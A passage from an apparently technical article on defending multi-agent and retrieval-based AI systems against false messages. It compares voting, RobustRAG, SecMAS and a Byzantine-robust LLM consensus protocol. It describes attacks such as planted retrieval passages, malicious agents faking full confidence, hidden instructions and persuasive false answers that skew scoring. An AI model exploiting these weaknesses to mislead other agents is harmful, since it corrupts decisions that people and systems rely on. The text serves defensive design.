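Lun and colleagues warn that ordinary breakdowns use up the same margin as attacks, so a team that tolerates two false messages and usually has one broken sensor can withstand only one attacker. They also warn that dependencies can be hidden, for example when two providers resell the same infrastructure. Their tests don't show how independent real routes are, because all the routes they tested ran on one shared system. MIRROR also can't help if the sender itself is compromised, since every route then carries the same false message. AME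 covers that case, so the two methods could work together.

An attacker may also invent senders. Suppose anyone can join a network that has eight honest members. With three fake members, 28 of the 55 pairs are clean, which is barely a majority. With four, 28 of 66 are clean, and the condition fails. With eight, it fails even for single messages. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because each fake member can validly sign its own messages. The designer needs a fixed list of members tied to physical machines, or a single slot for each operator no matter how many machines it runs. In the second case, n and C count operators.

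Honest senders can also fail together. Suppose nine drones each misreport an obstacle 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, more than two are wrong at once on about 5% of steps. If all the errors come from fog, all nine are wrong together on 10% of steps, and the vote then certifies a unanimous wrong answer. Recorded data can show whether the errors are independent. If they are, five or more drones would be wrong at once only about once in 1,100 steps, so a much higher frequency means that the errors share a cause. Using different types of sensors helps with shared errors, but adding more drones of the same type doesn't.

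If a single failure can corrupt half of the senders or more, voting can't protect the agent. The agent then needs a source it can trust without a vote, which is often only its own sensors.

### Do senders repeat what they have heard?

An honest sender that passes on a false report also sends a false message, so corrupted messages can far outnumber attackers. Suppose 29 drones report to a control station and one is compromised. Before reporting, each drone sends its findings to three others, which use them in their own reports.

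| Rounds of discussion before reporting | False messages, at most | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | none |

A designer can measure this by replaying a recorded run with the same movements, falsifying one sender's messages, and counting how many other senders' messages change. If the number grows from round to round, the simplest remedy is for senders to report only what they have observed themselves. If they need to pass on reports, they can forward the original message with its signature, and the receiving agent can file it under the sender that wrote it. The count of clean subsets then applies to the original sources again. False messages that stay in the receiving agent's own memory are a separate problem, and a system can have both.

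Sometimes discussion is the purpose of the system, as when several language models compare solutions to a problem. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol designed for this case, called Self-Anchored Consensus. A Byzantine fault is one in which an agent may behave in any way, including lying. In each round of the protocol, every agent scores its neighbors' answers with its own model, discards up to F of those that score below its own answer, and revises its answer using the rest.

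Honest agents that give wrong answers count toward F, just as misled senders count toward C. Lee and colleagues set F to 3 in their main tests, where one of the seven agents was malicious and two honest agents ran weaker models.

The method also requires that, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbors outside that group. This keeps the network from splitting into groups whose members receive answers only from each other once every agent has discarded F answers. In a fully connected team of seven, F can be at most 3.

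On 100 competition mathematics problems, the stronger agents were right about 77% to 81% of the time before the discussion and 77% to 80% after it. An earlier method relied on each agent's self-reported confidence. The malicious agent always reported full confidence, and the stronger agents' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50%. Under any voting rule, a receiving agent shouldn't weight messages by a number the sender supplies.

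In a harder test, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three malicious ones. The four solved every problem on their own, 93% after six rounds of discussion under the protocol, and only 10% under the earlier method. They would therefore have done better by ignoring all messages than by using the protocol. A test of AME needs the same comparison with an agent that doesn't communicate.

### Can the decisions be counted?

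A majority vote needs answers that can be identical, and a median needs answers that can be ordered, so neither works on free text. Several recent methods still obtain a guarantee by grouping or comparing sources, but each relies on something that AME's count doesn't need.

The defense by Tan and colleagues is the closest to AME. It requires that most subsets of the retrieved passages be clean, meaning they contain no planted passages. It compares the subsets by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and guarantees a limit on the angle by which planted passages can shift the result. With the model Mistral-7B on one set of search questions, this limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which probably leaves room for a text with quite a different meaning. The measured protection was much better, with the attack's success rate falling from 46% to 1%. However, the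 attacker planted 20% of eight passages, which is 1.6, and with subsets of three, most subsets are clean if one passage is planted but not if two are.

RobustRAG, the defense by Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer separately from each passage or from each of several disjoint groups, so a false passage can affect only one answer. It then counts how many answers contain each keyword, and the model writes a final answer from the keywords that reach a threshold. In their short-answer tests with ten answers, the threshold is two, so a single false passage can't get a word through unless an unaffected answer also contains it. It can only affect whether words that appear in exactly one unaffected answer get through.

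To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues list every set of keywords the attacker could produce, run the model on each set, and check that the right answer appears every time. This proves that the final answer is correct, while AME's certificate never proves that an action is correct. But their calculation requires the true passages and the right answer, so it can only evaluate the defense on test questions, not certify an answer in use. AME's check, however, works on messages as they arrive.

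In a test on 100 questions about current events, with one false passage among ten, Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly without an attack, and 38% could be certified. When the same kind of question came with a list of possible answers, an ordinary majority vote was possible, and the figures rose to 81% and 71%. Part of the increase probably comes from the list making the questions easier, but a designer who can replace free text with a fixed list of options should still do so. The 38% is a cautious figure, since the defended model still answered 72% correctly when malicious instructions were hidden in a passage.

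RobustRAG requires each passage or group of passages to contain enough information to answer the question by itself. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that meet this condition. When an answer combines facts from several passages, they suggest splitting the question into simpler ones. The same problem arises for an agent when each teammate has information about a different part of the situation.

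SecMAS, the method by Wang and colleagues, gives the same task to a group of agents and selects one of their answers. With ten agents, at most two of them malicious, it scores each answer by its similarity to the six answers most like it and picks the answer with the highest score. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two answers' embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

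The guarantee assumes that honest answers lie close to the true one. If they are all within ε of perfect similarity to it, the selected answer is within C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1))

for m agents with at most f malicious (this C is not the number of corrupted messages). For ten agents and two malicious ones, C² is about 10.2. If honest answers have a similarity of at least 0.95 to the truth, the selected answer is guaranteed only 0.49. To guarantee 0.9, honest answers must reach 0.99. Honest answers vary at random, so the full guarantee also holds only with a certain probability.

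In tests with two malicious agents in a group of ten, SecMAS reduced the success rate of every attack to nearly zero, including attacks designed to defeat it, while some attacks always succeeded against other methods. But similar texts can call for opposite actions. "The road is blocked north of the bridge" and "the road is blocked south of the bridge" probably have very similar embeddings, and a driver needs to know which is true.

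Self-Anchored Consensus guarantees that a reliable agent discards any answer that it scores below every reliable agent's answer. Suppose F is 1, and the agent scores its own answer 0.9 and three neighbors' answers 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. If the 0.6 answer is false and the other two are right, the agent discards the right answer it scored 0.3 and keeps the false one, but the guarantee still holds. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can reject correct answers and stay wrong. Their program also scores all the answers in one prompt, so a cleverly written false answer might lower the scores of honest ones. In AME, even a persuasive false message can't affect the result for a clean subset.

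### A decision for ten delivery drones

Suppose ten delivery drones fly over a city and share reports of obstacles, so each receives nine messages. The operator connects the drones through several gateways so that no gateway carries messages from more than two of any drone's teammates, and sets C to 2. A flaw in the shared flight software could still corrupt all nine messages at once, so no drone should depend on messages to stay in the air.

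The drones use these reports to make two kinds of decisions, the first of which is how to avoid a collision. Voting is the wrong method for this decision because usually only one teammate has recently flown down a given street, so its report of a new crane appears in only 8 of the 36 pairs. The other 28 pairs vote to fly on, and that action passes the check.

Each drone should instead fly slowly enough to stop within the range of its own sensors. A drone that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 meters per second squared needs about 36 meters to stop from 15 meters per second, which is within a sensor range of 50 meters. It may slow down in response to a teammate's report, but it should never use a report to exceed the speed its own sensors allow.

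The second decision is whether to take the main corridor across the city or a longer route along the river. All the drones use the corridor often, so most of them know whether it is open. With only two options, an action certificate guarantees little, so the operator needs the same-action certificate.

| Design | Policy runs per decision | False messages covered | Closest vote with a same-action certificate |
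|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 9 | 2 | 7 to 2 |
| All pairs | 36 | 2 | 34 to 2 |
| Three disjoint groups of three | 3 | 1 | 3 to 0 |
| No messages | 1 | all | no vote needed |

If seven honest drones agree and two lie, the vote over single messages is 7 to 2, which is just enough. The vote over pairs can be as close as 21 to 15, far short of what is needed. With three disjoint groups, even one liar can make the vote 2 to 1. Single messages are therefore the best choice for the corridor if one report is enough to decide. If some drones know only the corridor and others only the river route, each drone should remember its last trip on each route and report the two together.

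When the vote is too close, the drone can fly through the corridor slowly enough to stop and turn back if it finds the way blocked, which takes longer but is no less safe.

Ignoring messages may still be the better decision. If the corridor is closed on 5% of flights and a warning saves six minutes, messages save an average of 18 seconds per flight, which may not justify the cost of the radio links and their upkeep. Also, if one honest drone is out of service, two liars can limit the vote to 6 to 2 and prevent certification on every flight. An operator who relies on certified route changes should therefore keep at least one spare drone in the air.
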